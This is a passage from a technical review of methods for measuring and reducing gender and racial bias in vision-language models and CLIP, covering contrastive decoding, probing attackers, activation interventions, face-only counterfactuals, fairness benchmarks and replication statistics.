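| InstructBLIP | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Shikra | 5% → 44.2% | 8% → 73.2% | 72.1% → 76.6% |

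If every LLaVA answer without a gender counted as wrong, the share of correct answers would still rise from 67% to 91% on COCO and from 93% to 95% on FACET, but it would fall from 97% to 93% on FairFace. InstructBLIP gives the clearest evidence because its coverage did not change. Shikra's original scores on FACET and COCO are a poor basis for comparison because they come from so few gendered answers.

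LLaVA's original error rate on COCO, 33%, is also suspiciously high. The worst of the nine captioners in the LIBRA experiments had an error rate of 23.6%. The scoring rule may be part of the reason, because it labels an answer female if it contains any female word, even if the answer also mentions a man. If the code matches parts of words, as the formula's notation suggests, "there" and "other" also count as female words because they contain "her".

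Even a perfect score would show only that the model names gender correctly, not whether it associates women with particular jobs or traits. In the comparison of masks, the ordinary model named 2,474 men and 2,526 women. With the chosen mask, it named 2,305 men and 2,486 women, a slightly less even split. The paper reports a statistically significant imbalance for the ordinary model, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance almost half the time.

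To check general ability, the researchers used POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture. Accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.1% for LLaVA, but fell from 81.5% to 80.7% for InstructBLIP and from 81.7% to 79.8% for Shikra. LLaVA found fewer of the objects that were present (75.8%, down from 82.3%) but also reported fewer objects that were absent, so its accuracy barely changed.

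### Subtracting the answer to a blank image

Contrastive decoding uses a mask or noise to estimate what the model would answer without the picture. The system runs the model once with the real image and again with a blank or noisy one, then subtracts the second set of scores from the first:

S = S_image − S_blank

Suppose a photograph shows a female guard and the question is "Is the guard a man or a woman?" With the real image, the model gives "man" a score of 2.0 and "woman" 1.6. With a black image, it gives "man" 1.5 and "woman" 0.2, because the word "guard" suggests a man. Subtracting the black-image scores from the real-image scores leaves 0.5 for "man" and 1.4 for "woman", so the answer changes to "woman", which is correct.

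The method works in this example because the stereotype comes from a word in the question. If the question were "Is this person a man or a woman?", the guard's uniform would appear only in the picture. The black image would hide it, so the second run would not contain the uniform's effect and subtraction could not remove that effect.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, point out that subtraction can also discard useful visual evidence. Their method therefore applies it selectively:

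1. Measure the margin between the two highest-scoring answers. If it is wide, keep the original answer.
2. Otherwise, subtract the scores for a black image. Do this for two wordings of the instruction and keep the higher result for each possible answer.
3. If the margin is still narrow, compare the real image with a grey, blurred or partly covered version. Add the difference to the scores only if it makes the decision clear enough.

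DRBench collects questions to which a model gives the same wrong answer when the image is replaced with a black one, or different answers when the prompt changes. On this benchmark, the method raised accuracy from 14.5% to 33.1% for Qwen2-VL and from 12.6% to 31.8% for the newer Qwen3-VL. These gains look large partly because the benchmark selects questions on which the model fails. On the complete datasets, Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose only from 80.6% to 81.1%. The method ran the model an average of 2.9 to 4.9 times per DRBench question, depending on the model.

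These experiments show a reduction in language bias, but none compares results across social groups, such as men and women. The first step could also limit the method's effect on stereotypes. If a model is very confident that a female guard is a man, the margin is wide, so the answer stays the same. Gu and colleagues limit the method to choosing among fixed candidate answers, so it does not cover free captioning.

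The closest evidence on social bias comes from a related method, Self-Debias, which Xiao and colleagues compared with their own method of combining answers for several groups. Self-Debias adds a prompt that encourages a biased answer and contrasts the result with the ordinary answer, rather than blanking the image. On GenderBias-VL, the bias score barely changed for LLaVA-1.5 (23.2 to 23.3) and fell modestly for Qwen3-VL (15.7 to 14.8) and InternVL2 (16.2 to 13.6). Racial bias on ModSCAN fell by an average of 10%. However, InternVL2's accuracy on the general test MMMU dropped sharply, from 50.0% to 40.7%.

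## Probing and counterfactual studies: is the attribute still there, and is it used?

Most of the experiments so far compared a model's answers before and after treatment. A better score doesn't show whether the treated embedding still contains information about gender or race, or whether a different face would have changed the answer. To find out, researchers train attackers to recover the attribute from the embedding, alter the model's internal activations, or edit the photograph.

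### Training an attacker

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, studied text-only models that classify tweets, for example by sentiment. An encoder turns each tweet into an embedding, and a classifier predicts the label. After training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a separate network, the attacker, to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the embeddings, using dialect as a proxy for race. They tested the attacker on tweets it had not seen. Each group supplied half of the tweets, so chance accuracy was 50%.

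A failed attacker may simply have been too weak or had too little data, and Elazar and Goldberg showed how misleading such a failure can be. They used adversarial training against an attacker called the adversary. The adversary minimizes its own prediction loss, while the encoder minimizes

L_task − λ · L_adversary

where λ sets how strongly the encoder tries to make the adversary fail. For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy dropped to 49.0%. A new attacker with the same architecture then reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed. Without adversarial training, the figure was 64.5%, so the method had removed only part of the information. One likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing to defeat the adversary's current rule. It can do so by moving the information around, whereas the new attacker faces an embedding that no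 longer moves.

A larger adversary did not reliably reduce leakage. When the training data linked sentiment to race, leakage was 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with the standard one, 68.7% with one that had a much larger hidden layer, and 58.6% with five adversaries together. Dropout on the embedding, which masks random coordinates during training, brought no further improvement.

An attacker's success can also be misleading. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) repeated the gender and age experiments and then applied the trained attackers to writers from other sources. On two other collections of tweets, the attackers predicted gender with only 50.7% to 52.6% accuracy, with or without adversarial training, apparently because they had learned patterns peculiar to the original sample. One exception was age in blog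 posts, which an attacker still predicted with 55.1% accuracy after adversarial training. The researchers did not retest race, and their result leaves open whether an attacker trained on the new writers would have done better.

### What survives in "debiased" word embeddings

The best-known recovery study concerns text-only word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods that resemble later edits to CLIP. One removes the "she"-to-"he" direction from the vector of every word that should be neutral. The other trains the embeddings to store gender in the last coordinate, which users can then drop.

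Both methods do well on the measure they target, a word's position along the he–she direction. Gonen and Goldberg therefore labelled each word by its original lean towards "he" or "she" and checked whether they could recover that lean in other ways. For the method that drops a coordinate, "before" means ordinary embeddings trained on the same text.

| Test | Direction removed (before → after) | Coordinate dropped (before → after) |
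|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two automatic clusters and the original lean | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Nonlinear attacker's accuracy on the original lean | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| Correlation between a word's lean and its share of male-leaning neighbours | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.77 → 0.74 |

The clustering used the 1,000 most gendered words and no labels. The attacker learned from 1,000 words and predicted the lean of 4,000 others.

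The gender association survives removal of the gender direction because that direction contributes little to the similarity between two words. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have embeddings of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.60, and a component of 0.2 each along the gender direction. That direction adds only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to their dot product. After its removal, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04) = 0.58. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

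Gonen and Goldberg argue that these groupings matter more than the link to "she". If a classifier learns from biased hiring decisions to mark down one stereotypically female word, it can also mark down that word's neighbours. However, the test makes recovery easier by using the most strongly gendered words. The attacker also recovers a word's stereotype rather than a person's gender.

### Recovery from CLIP embeddings

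*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) applies a similar test to SFID, the method that overwrites an embedding's most gender-predictive coordinates with average values. The researchers overwrote 100 coordinates in embeddings of FairFace photographs, separately for gender, race and age, and trained linear attackers to predict each attribute before and after. Accuracy fell by less than 1% for each attribute and stayed far above chance (50% for gender, 14.3% for seven race groups and 11.1% for nine age groups).

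The attackers must have used the remaining coordinates, as expected if gender information is spread thinly over the embedding. Even a simple attacker succeeded, which makes the finding hard to dismiss. But SFID had reduced the gender skew of CLIP's image search in earlier tests, so it can evidently change how CLIP ranks photographs while leaving gender available to any other program that uses the embeddings.

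Retraining may bring the attribute back into use. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) studies classifiers that convert a CLIP embedding into scores for readable concepts and then predict a label from those scores. The researchers deleted the concepts they considered biased and retrained the classifier, but fairness did not improve. They suspect but did not confirm that the retrained classifier used gender information in the remaining concept scores. Adversarial training on ordinary CLIP embeddings lowered bias amplification from 8.7% to 7.2%, while accuracy fell from 44.1% to 42.8%.

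### What a generative VLM encodes and what it answers

A generative VLM has a vector for every patch at every layer, so there is no single embedding to attack. Marin-Llobet and colleagues developed the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS) to measure gender associations in these vectors without training an attacker. They applied it to four VLMs, using images of workers in 15 occupations in which the viewer cannot determine the worker's gender.

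LALS works in four steps:

1. Embed a list of male words, such as "father", and a list of female words, such as "wife", with the VLM's own text embeddings.
2. Take the vector for one patch at one layer and project it into the same space, using an existing method called LatentLens.
3. Find the 20 nearest words. Count each female word as +1 and each male word as −1, and take the average.
4. Average the scores of the 5% of patches with the strongest lean in either direction.

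If 14 of a patch's 20 nearest words are female and 6 are male, its score is (14 − 6) / 20 = +0.4. The paper prints 21 words for each gender but also reports a check with 50 neighbours, so the full list must be longer.

LALS scores were close to zero for scenes without people, and shuffling the gender labels of the words removed 98% of the signal. For pictures where gender was ambiguous, the scores correlated only moderately (r = 0.52) with the predictions of an attacker trained on pictures with visible gender. LALS also depends on the LatentLens projection, which may be unreliable in early layers.

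For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the middle layers leaned female, but the models' most common guess was "male". Each of the four models guessed "male" for 82% to 88% of the florist images. The female signal typically peaked in the middle of the network and then faded or reversed before the output. The male signal for firefighters and construction workers lasted to the end. No occupation showed the opposite mismatch, with a male lean inside the model and mostly female answers.

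Safety training does not seem to have created this pattern, because a version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning also showed a milder form of it. Clothing strongly affected the internal signal. Pink scrubs more than doubled a nurse's female score compared with blue ones, and a pink hat roughly halved a construction worker's male score. Masking only the face would leave these clothing cues visible.

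Gender-neutral output doesn't show that a model's internal representations are also neutral. Three of the four models almost always wrote "person" in their descriptions, but their middle layers still leaned toward male or female.

Weakening a model's internal gender signal also does not necessarily make its answers less gendered. Marin-Llobet and colleagues projected a gender direction out of every visual token at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, then had the model guess the gender of workers in images that did not show it, so neither "male" nor "female" was a justified answer. For nurses, preschool teachers, librarians and florists, the projection reduced the internal signal by about 60% to 90%, but the guesses became more male. The share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, while it stayed at zero for firefighters. With 20 images per occupation,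 the smaller changes could be due to chance. The drop for nurses still points to a risk in erasing gender from visual tokens, because the female signal had been offsetting a male default elsewhere in the model.

Associations inside the model matter most when another system reuses its embeddings. In a small pilot, about 70% to 80% of the reference pictures closest to images of florists and preschool teachers showed women. The women in the reference pictures were in indoor service settings and the men in outdoor physical ones, so the embeddings may have matched the setting rather than gender.

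### Holding information and using it

Suppose a model scores "guard" using only the uniform, while another coordinate of the embedding records gender. An attacker can read gender from that coordinate, but changing the coordinate doesn't affect the score because the model doesn't use it for scoring.

Only an intervention can show whether a model uses an attribute it encodes. Marin-Llobet and colleagues added a female direction to the middle layers of Qwen2-VL for three occupations where the model usually guessed "male". As they increased the strength of this direction, the share of "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100%. A random vector of the same size barely changed the answers, so the effect was specific to gender rather than a result of general damage to the model.

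Activation replacement is a more systematic version of this test. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues applied it layer by layer. For a photograph of a male guard, the procedure is:

1. Ask "Is there a male guard in the photo?" and store one layer's activations, A₀.
2. Ask the same question with "female" and store the activations A₁.
3. Ask the second question again, but replace that layer's activations with 0.4 · A₀ + 0.6 · A₁.

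The layer's indirect effect is the average change the replacement causes in the model's preference for "yes" over "no". For LLaVA-1.5-7B on FACET photographs, changing the gender word shifted this preference by 0.116 in total. The indirect effect was 0.076 in the last language layer, or 65% of the total, and 0.038 in the first.

These figures measure sensitivity, not unfairness, because the answer should change when the question asks about a woman instead of a man. Showing improper use would require a case where gender is irrelevant to the question.

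The results for LLaVA's image encoder are also puzzling. The encoder processes the photograph without the question, so its activations should be identical in both runs and replacing them should have no effect. The paper nevertheless reports effects of about 0.04 for these layers. InstructBLIP's image encoder also works without the question, and there the effects were close to zero, as expected.

### Sensitive layers are not always good places to edit

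Zhao, Wang and colleagues then weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one at a time, by scaling down some of their weights. They compared each layer's indirect effect with the change in a bias score, the average probability of answering "yes" when the question names the wrong gender. The score started at 0.326. These are the results when they scaled the weights to 70%:

| Layer | Size of indirect effect | Reported bias reduction |
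|---|---|---|
| First language layer | 0.038 | 0.043 |
| Middle language layer | 0.069 | 0.003 |
| Last language layer | 0.076 | 0.182 |
| First vision layer | 0.039 | 0.183 |
| Middle vision layer | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Last vision layer | 0.040 | 0.161 |

The middle language layer had the second-largest indirect effect, but weakening it changed almost nothing. The researchers report a correlation of 0.33 between a layer's indirect effect and the change from weakening it. The six pairs in their table give −0.18, and they don't explain the discrepancy. With six layers, even a correlation of 0.33 could easily arise by chance, so the experiment doesn't support using the size of the indirect effect to choose where to edit.

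The reported reductions may actually be increases. The paper's formula subtracts the old score from the new one, so a positive value should mean that the score rose. If so, weakening the vision layers raised the probability of a wrong "yes" from about 0.33 to 0.5, as would be expected if the model could no longer process the image of the person properly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues warn that the changes in the vision layers may reflect lost ability, and they did not test the edited model on other tasks.

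The study also tested whether a layer's ordinary variation, without forced replacement, explains the change in answers. It describes this natural effect as near zero and concludes that a model can represent gender without using it. However, its main tables list natural effects about as large as the forced ones. The distinction between representing and using information is sound, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

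*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) provides clearer evidence that the model uses the attribute. The researchers replaced the output of four attention heads near the end of CLIP's image encoder with average values. Across 42 professions, gender bias fell and accuracy rose. The researchers confirmed the effect by comparing these heads with randomly chosen ones from the same layers. A single head in the last layer accounted for most of the effect. But bias that fell for "doctor" reappeared for "nurse", so an average over professions can hide bias moving from one to another. Editing the candidate heads for age had weaker and less consistent effects, which suggests that age information is more spread out.

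### Editing only the face

Counterfactual tests change the person in an image and observe the model's answer. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FOCUS, a dataset of 480 images for such tests. It starts from eight real photographs for each of six occupations (CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer). An image editor gave each person ten different faces, covering five racial groups and two genders, while keeping the clothes, pose and background. In a quality check, 97.9% of the faces showed the intended combination of race and gender.

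The researchers tested five VLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one task, they gave the model two versions of the same photograph and asked it to choose who earned more, who was more educated or whom a user would feel more comfortable approaching. They presented each pair in both orders and discarded 19.2% of comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer.

Income choices tended to favour men, and safety choices tended to favour women. In the four models with reported figures, the preferred group in each pairing of demographic groups won on average 88% to 93% of the time for income and 68% to 79% for safety. For education, the average ranged from 68% for Llama 3.2 to 92% for Gemini. These figures measure how consistent a preference is, not how large, because a model that must choose can pick the same group nearly every time on the basis of a tiny difference in scores.

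In another task, models recommended a salary based on a face and a short biography with no demographic details. The researchers paired every portrait with 50 biographies for its occupation, which produced 24,000 cases. Changing only the face shifted the recommended salary, most strongly for CEOs. The direction and size of the racial gaps varied by model and occupation, and gender gaps were usually smaller.

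Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers on FOCUS with its answers on VisBias, a collection of ordinary photographs in which the setting varies too. They measured how far its multiple-choice answers about each group differed from the overall distribution. For salary, the difference was 11.7 on VisBias and 4.7 on FOCUS for men, and 19.4 and 3.9 for Black people. Clothing and setting could account for much of the drop from VisBias to FOCUS, though the two collections also contain different photographs. For education, the difference for Black people was larger on FOCUS (4.9 against 2.5), so controlling the scene does not always reduce the measured gap.

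A face-only test is unsuitable on its own for a method that masks faces. If the mask covers everything the editor changed, all ten versions become the same image, so the model must give the same answer and would pass even if it relied entirely on clothing. Small edits to hair or collars outside the mask could also make the model fail for reasons unrelated to the face. The researchers acknowledge such changes, as well as slight differences in apparent age and expression.

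### Consistent predictions can coexist with unequal errors

A classifier can treat men and women differently as groups even if its predictions stay the same when a face is edited. Suppose it labels people "blond" if and only if they have long hair. Editing the face but not the hair length then changes no predictions. If 80% of blond women and 20% of blond men have long hair, the true positive rates for women and men still differ by 60 points.

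Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, found this problem in image-only classifiers. They edited the sex-related features of faces from CelebA and LFW, another collection of face photographs, and kept 230 CelebA pairs and 144 LFW pairs after five people checked the results. Counterfactual disparity is the share of pairs in which the prediction changes. The researchers measured the equalized odds gap on the original test photographs, using the larger of the true positive and false positive gaps.

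The table shows results for predicting blond hair on CelebA. Counterfactual pairing trains the classifier to represent each original face and its edited version similarly. LASSI, the smoothing method, uses noise to certify that similar faces get the same label.

| Method | Accuracy | Counterfactual disparity | Equalized odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 |
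| Counterfactual pairing | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 |
| LASSI | 91.1% | 9.7% | 31.8 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 |

Counterfactual pairing made predictions much more consistent but slightly widened the group gap. In smile detection on LFW, the disparity fell from 18.1% to 9.2%, while the group gap rose from 7.7 to 8.7 points.

LASSI, whose result is especially relevant to noise methods, narrowed the group gap, but its predictions changed almost as often as with ordinary training. With 230 pairs, a rate of 10% has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the difference between 10.3% and 9.7% means little. LASSI's certificate covers movement along a direction in its own generative model, but edited photographs can differ in other ways.

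Jung, Yu and colleagues explain the mismatch with attributes that correlate with sex but that the edit leaves alone, such as hair length. For a classifier whose predictions never change under the edit, they prove that

Equalized odds gap ≤ max over y, y′ of Σₓ P(x | y) · max |P(Ŷ = y′ | x, g) − P(Ŷ = y′ | x, g′)|

Here x is the evidence for the task, y is the true label, y′ is a possible prediction, and g and g′ are any two versions of the correlated attribute. If hair length cannot change the prediction, the right-hand side is zero and so is the gap. If it can, the gap may be large, but the formula doesn't imply that it must be.

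To test the explanation, the researchers edited hair length, which changed 15.3% of the ordinary classifier's predictions and 20.4% of predictions made after counterfactual pairing. The pairing, meant to reduce reliance on one cue, had apparently increased reliance on another, as the theory of noise and masking predicts when a proxy remains visible.

Counterfactual distillation addresses both problems. It trains a new classifier to match the average of an ordinary classifier's representations of the original and edited faces. The ordinary classifier is a useful teacher because it relies less on hair length than the one trained by counterfactual pairing. Hair-length edits changed only 10.9% of the new classifier's predictions.

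Narrowing a group gap doesn't guarantee consistent predictions. One method designed for group fairness cut the gap on LFW from 7.7 to 2.2 points but reduced the disparity only from 18.1% to 16.1%.

### A protocol for testing noise and masks

A test of a noise or masking method should look for the attribute, its proxies and its effect on later decisions. The following protocol combines the checks above:

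1. Freeze the treated model and train several new attackers, including linear classifiers and neural networks of different sizes. Give them everything that later components receive, including patch tokens. Rescale very noisy inputs or leave them out in some runs, because large random values can disrupt an attacker's training, as probably happened in the *FairNVT* experiments. Test on new people from the same collection and from another one, and compare the result with always guessing the larger group. Repeat the test within each occupation, since linear erasure can equalize men's and women's overall averages without equalizing them among guards.

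2. Give the attackers repeated outputs for the same photograph, for example 1, 5 and 50 noise draws. Do the same with random masks, because several masks together may reveal every patch. If the system reuses one fixed draw for each photograph, use different photographs of the same person.

3. Vary the proxies while keeping the person the same. For example, show the same women and men in a guard's uniform and in ordinary clothes. If the uniform raises the probability that the model calls a woman "a man" from 5% to 40%, the stereotype still affects the output. Check the background too, since it can reveal gender even when a mask covers the whole person.

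4. Change the apparent gender or race of the face and record how often the answer changes. For comparison, rerun the original photograph with new noise and replace the face with another of the same group. If answers change in 12% of reruns, 13% of same-gender replacements and 20% of replacements with the other gender, only about 7 points point to gender. For methods that mask the face, edit the visible body and clothing as well.

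5. Train a new classifier on the treated embeddings for a task that the developers did not use. Make the attribute tempting by skewing the training data, so that four in five positive examples come from one group, but keep the test data balanced. Compare the gaps and each group's accuracy with those of a classifier trained on untreated embeddings.

The last step is essential when a developer releases embeddings, because others can then train their own classifiers on them. A captioning service that never releases its embeddings faces less risk from new classifiers, so the tests of proxies and counterfactual faces matter more there.

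## Comparative benchmarks and replications: do the gains hold, and at what cost?

Most of the results so far come from the people who designed the method being tested, who also chose the datasets, settings and competing methods. Independent comparisons run many methods on the same data. The better ones also report accuracy for each group, which shows whether any group's accuracy improved when the gap between groups narrowed.

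### Ordinary training is hard to beat

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared 13 ways to reduce bias in image-only classifiers, then tested CLIP-type models and generative VLMs on the same tasks. Four of its seven datasets show people. The models had to recognize wavy hair in CelebA, gender in UTKFace, ethnicity in FairFace and whether a face was visible in FACET. Two others contain medical images of skin. The last, Waterbirds, tests whether a model relies on the background to classify a bird.

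In this benchmark, a remedy does no harm if

R_a(remedy) ≤ R_a(ordinary training) for every group a

where R_a is the average error for group a. A badly tuned ordinary model would make this condition too easy to meet. The researchers therefore searched over optimizers, learning rates and other settings, and picked the ordinary model that came closest to the best accuracy any run had achieved for each group. They searched separately for the best settings of each remedy and averaged five runs. The whole benchmark took more than 10,000 hours of GPU time.

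The table counts the datasets on which each remedy helped or hurt the two groups, compared with ordinary training.

| Remedy | Both groups gain | Only the worse-served group gains | Both lose | Only the better-served group gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to training images (RandAugment) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pulling together images of the same class across groups (FSCL) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
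| Adversarial training (LAFTR) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Penalty on the gap (GapReg) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| All 12 remedies except RandAugment | 22 | 9 | 39 | 13 |

Excluding RandAugment, both groups lost accuracy in 39 of 83 tests and both gained in 22. Tan and colleagues conclude that most specialized methods do not significantly outperform carefully tuned ordinary training.

RandAugment distorts training images at random, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. It was not designed to reduce bias, but it is the closest method in the benchmark to random noise, though it changes pixels rather than embeddings. The accuracy gap between groups narrowed on two of the seven datasets and widened on the other five, which only partly supports the researchers' claim that RandAugment consistently improves parity. On FairFace, the gap grew from 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points while accuracy rose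 for both men and women. The no-harm condition allows this because it protects each group's accuracy without requiring the gap to narrow.

GapReg penalizes the gap between groups directly, much like the fairness loss in *FairNVT*. On CelebA, it raised the demographic parity score from 67.2 to 75.9, where 100 is perfect. Accuracy fell slightly for both genders, from 83.8% to 83.2% for the gender with lower accuracy and from 90.5% to 89.1% for the other.

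Ten of the 13 remedies raised accuracy on Waterbirds, but only two did on CelebA. Tan and colleagues suspect that a link between birds and backgrounds is easier to remove than differences between social groups. Success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method reduces social bias, though researchers have also used it to support masking methods such as DSA.

### Good parity scores from poor classifiers

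None of the 13 remedies adds noise to embeddings or masks people, but the CLIP tests include SFID, which overwrites the coordinates that best predict the protected attribute. All figures are percentages or percentage points, except the parity score.

| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for worse-served group | Accuracy gap | Parity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.1 → 72.1 | 67.4 → 66.4 | 16.0 → 13.7 | 81.3 → 93.2 |
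| UTKFace | 96.7 → 96.7 | 95.9 → 96.0 | 1.9 → 1.6 | 93.9 → 95.0 |
| FairFace | 57.4 → 52.7 | 57.2 → 51.6 | 0.3 → 2.4 | 98.4 → 98.5 |
| FACET | 33.1 → 33.3 | 31.4 → 31.5 | 7.1 → 7.4 | 98.9 → 99.8 |

The parity score improved on all four datasets of people. On CelebA, the accuracy gap between genders narrowed only because accuracy fell by more than three points for the better-served gender and by about one point for the other. On FairFace, both genders lost accuracy and the gap widened. UTKFace was the only dataset where a small improvement came with almost no loss of accuracy.

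The FACET results show that a model can score well on parity without being accurate. A face is visible in about a third of FACET's photographs, so a model that always answered "visible" would be right about 33% of the time and have perfect parity. CLIP's results are close to that with or without SFID.

Generative VLMs can also score well on parity while being inaccurate. On CelebA, the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 recognized wavy hair with 44.8% accuracy, worse than a coin toss, yet its parity score was 91.9. Llama 4 Scout was 83.7% accurate, but its parity score was only 71.5, possibly because wavy hair is more common in one gender.

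### Larger models are not reliably fairer

The benchmark offers little evidence that bias fades as models grow, so it gives developers little reason to wait for better models instead of editing current ones. Averaged over the benchmark's datasets, the accuracy gap of LLaVA-1.6 rose from 3.9 to 7.3 points between the smallest and largest versions. Gemma 3's gap fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and then rose to 3.2. The generative VLMs in the benchmark date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

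*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. It measured each model's accuracy on ImageNet and its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. The CelebA groups combined gender with blond or non-blond hair. The UrbanCars groups, which are not social groups, combined a type of car with a background and a nearby object.

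| Property of the model | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | With CelebA worst-group accuracy | With UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models are often trained on more data, so the researchers also made 26 comparisons in which only model size differed. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was lower in 16 of the 26, with an average loss of 0.6 points. Chance could easily produce that split, so the result is better evidence that size doesn't help than that it does harm.

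Training data had a clearer effect. Models trained on one filtered collection of about two billion pairs averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two averages cover different architectures, so they don't establish that filtering caused the whole difference, as Sarridis and colleagues claim. However, their comparisons of models that differ only in training data also suggest that filtering helps. Choosing a model with better training data may therefore help more than editing the embeddings of a model trained on worse data.

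### How many runs a claim needs

Training the same model twice gives different results, so a method can look fair by luck. Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, measured this variation for a method that uses neither noise nor masking. FairCLIP retrains CLIP on eye scans and clinical notes, using the loss

L = L_CLIP + λ · Σ d(D, D_a)

D is the distribution of match scores between scans and notes for all patients, and D_a is the same distribution for group a. The Sinkhorn distance d measures how much D_a would have to change to match D, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The retrained CLIP is then tested on detecting glaucoma from the scans.

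FairCLIP reported gains in both fairness and accuracy. But its code differed from its published formulas, and it selected models on the test set, which favours versions that happen to do well on that set. Bakker and colleagues selected models on separate data and repeated each experiment three times. The table gives averages and standard deviations for the original code.

| Attribute | Parity gap, ordinary retraining (points) | Parity gap, FairCLIP (points) | AUROC, FairCLIP |
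|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.8 ± 5.7 | 11.8 ± 6.8 | 0.663 ± 0.016 |
| Gender | 3.0 ± 3.1 | 5.7 ± 1.2 | 0.657 ± 0.020 |
| Ethnicity | 11.4 ± 4.9 | 5.5 ± 5.5 | 0.653 ± 0.042 |
| Language | 7.4 ± 6.1 | 5.3 ± 5.0 | 0.642 ± 0.016 |

FairCLIP was less accurate for every attribute than ordinary retraining, which had an AUROC of 0.701. The parity gap widened for two attributes and narrowed for two, but most of these changes were smaller than the standard deviations. A corrected version of the code did not consistently improve fairness or accuracy either.

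A standard formula gives the approximate number of runs needed for each method:

n ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the true difference between the methods. With this many runs, a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If s is 6 points, as it roughly is here, detecting a 5-point improvement takes about 23 runs per method, and detecting a 3-point improvement takes about 63. Three runs are enough only if results vary much less from run to run. *FairNVT*'s results come from few runs, so differences of a few points call for caution.

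More runs don't help if the test set contains too few people from one group. About 4% of the patients are Hispanic, or roughly 84 of the 2,000 in the test set. If the model labels half of them positive, that rate alone has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. An adequate report would therefore give both the variation between runs and the margin of error due to sample size.

The experiment also shows that making groups' score distributions similar, which is FairCLIP's training goal, does not guarantee fairness or useful scores. When FairCLIP was trained to equalize language groups, the distance for Spanish speakers fell from about 28,900 to 264, but their AUROC also fell, from 0.628 to 0.509, which is practically chance. The test set contains few Spanish speakers, so the size of this drop is uncertain.

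### Over-debiasing

CLIP can also lose accuracy if its image and text embeddings no longer match well. In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) use the term "over-debiasing" for methods that reduce bias but seriously weaken this match. They attribute the problem to treating images and texts unequally.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for gender and one for activity. A photograph of a woman skiing and its caption both have the embedding (3, 4), so their cosine similarity is 1. Removing gender from only the caption's embedding changes that embedding to (0, 4) and lowers the similarity to 0.8. Removing gender from the photograph's embedding too brings the similarity back to 1.

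This repair works only if gender occupies the same coordinates in the image and text embeddings. CLIP-clip depends on this because it uses the images to choose which coordinates to delete from both. But one of those coordinates might mainly distinguish sport from office work in the texts. Deleting it would remove useful content from the text embeddings and leave their gender associations in other coordinates.

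Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP for several associations and found different ones in its image and text embeddings. The image embeddings significantly linked men with careers and women with family. In the text embeddings, the significant associations were those involving race and those between gender and science. The image embeddings linked gender with science only weakly, and in the opposite direction. These tests measure whole embeddings, not particular coordinates, so they make the explanation plausible but don't prove it.

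The researchers' own method trains a small network to estimate the biased part of each embedding and subtracts that part. One loss aligns the estimated bias in images with that in texts. Another reduces the distance between captions such as "a photo of a male dancer" and "a photo of a female dancer" while preserving their match with images. The table shows results for gender with CLIP ViT-B/16. The methods that needed training photographs used FairFace.

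| Method | MaxSkew, FairFace | MaxSkew, UTKFace | MaxSkew, FACET | ImageNet accuracy | Correct photograph in top five, Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.218 | 0.114 | 0.478 | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.478 | 68.0% | 83.0% |
| Calibrated prompt projection | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.460 | 65.1% | 86.1% |
| Joint method | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.446 | 68.1% | 84.3% |

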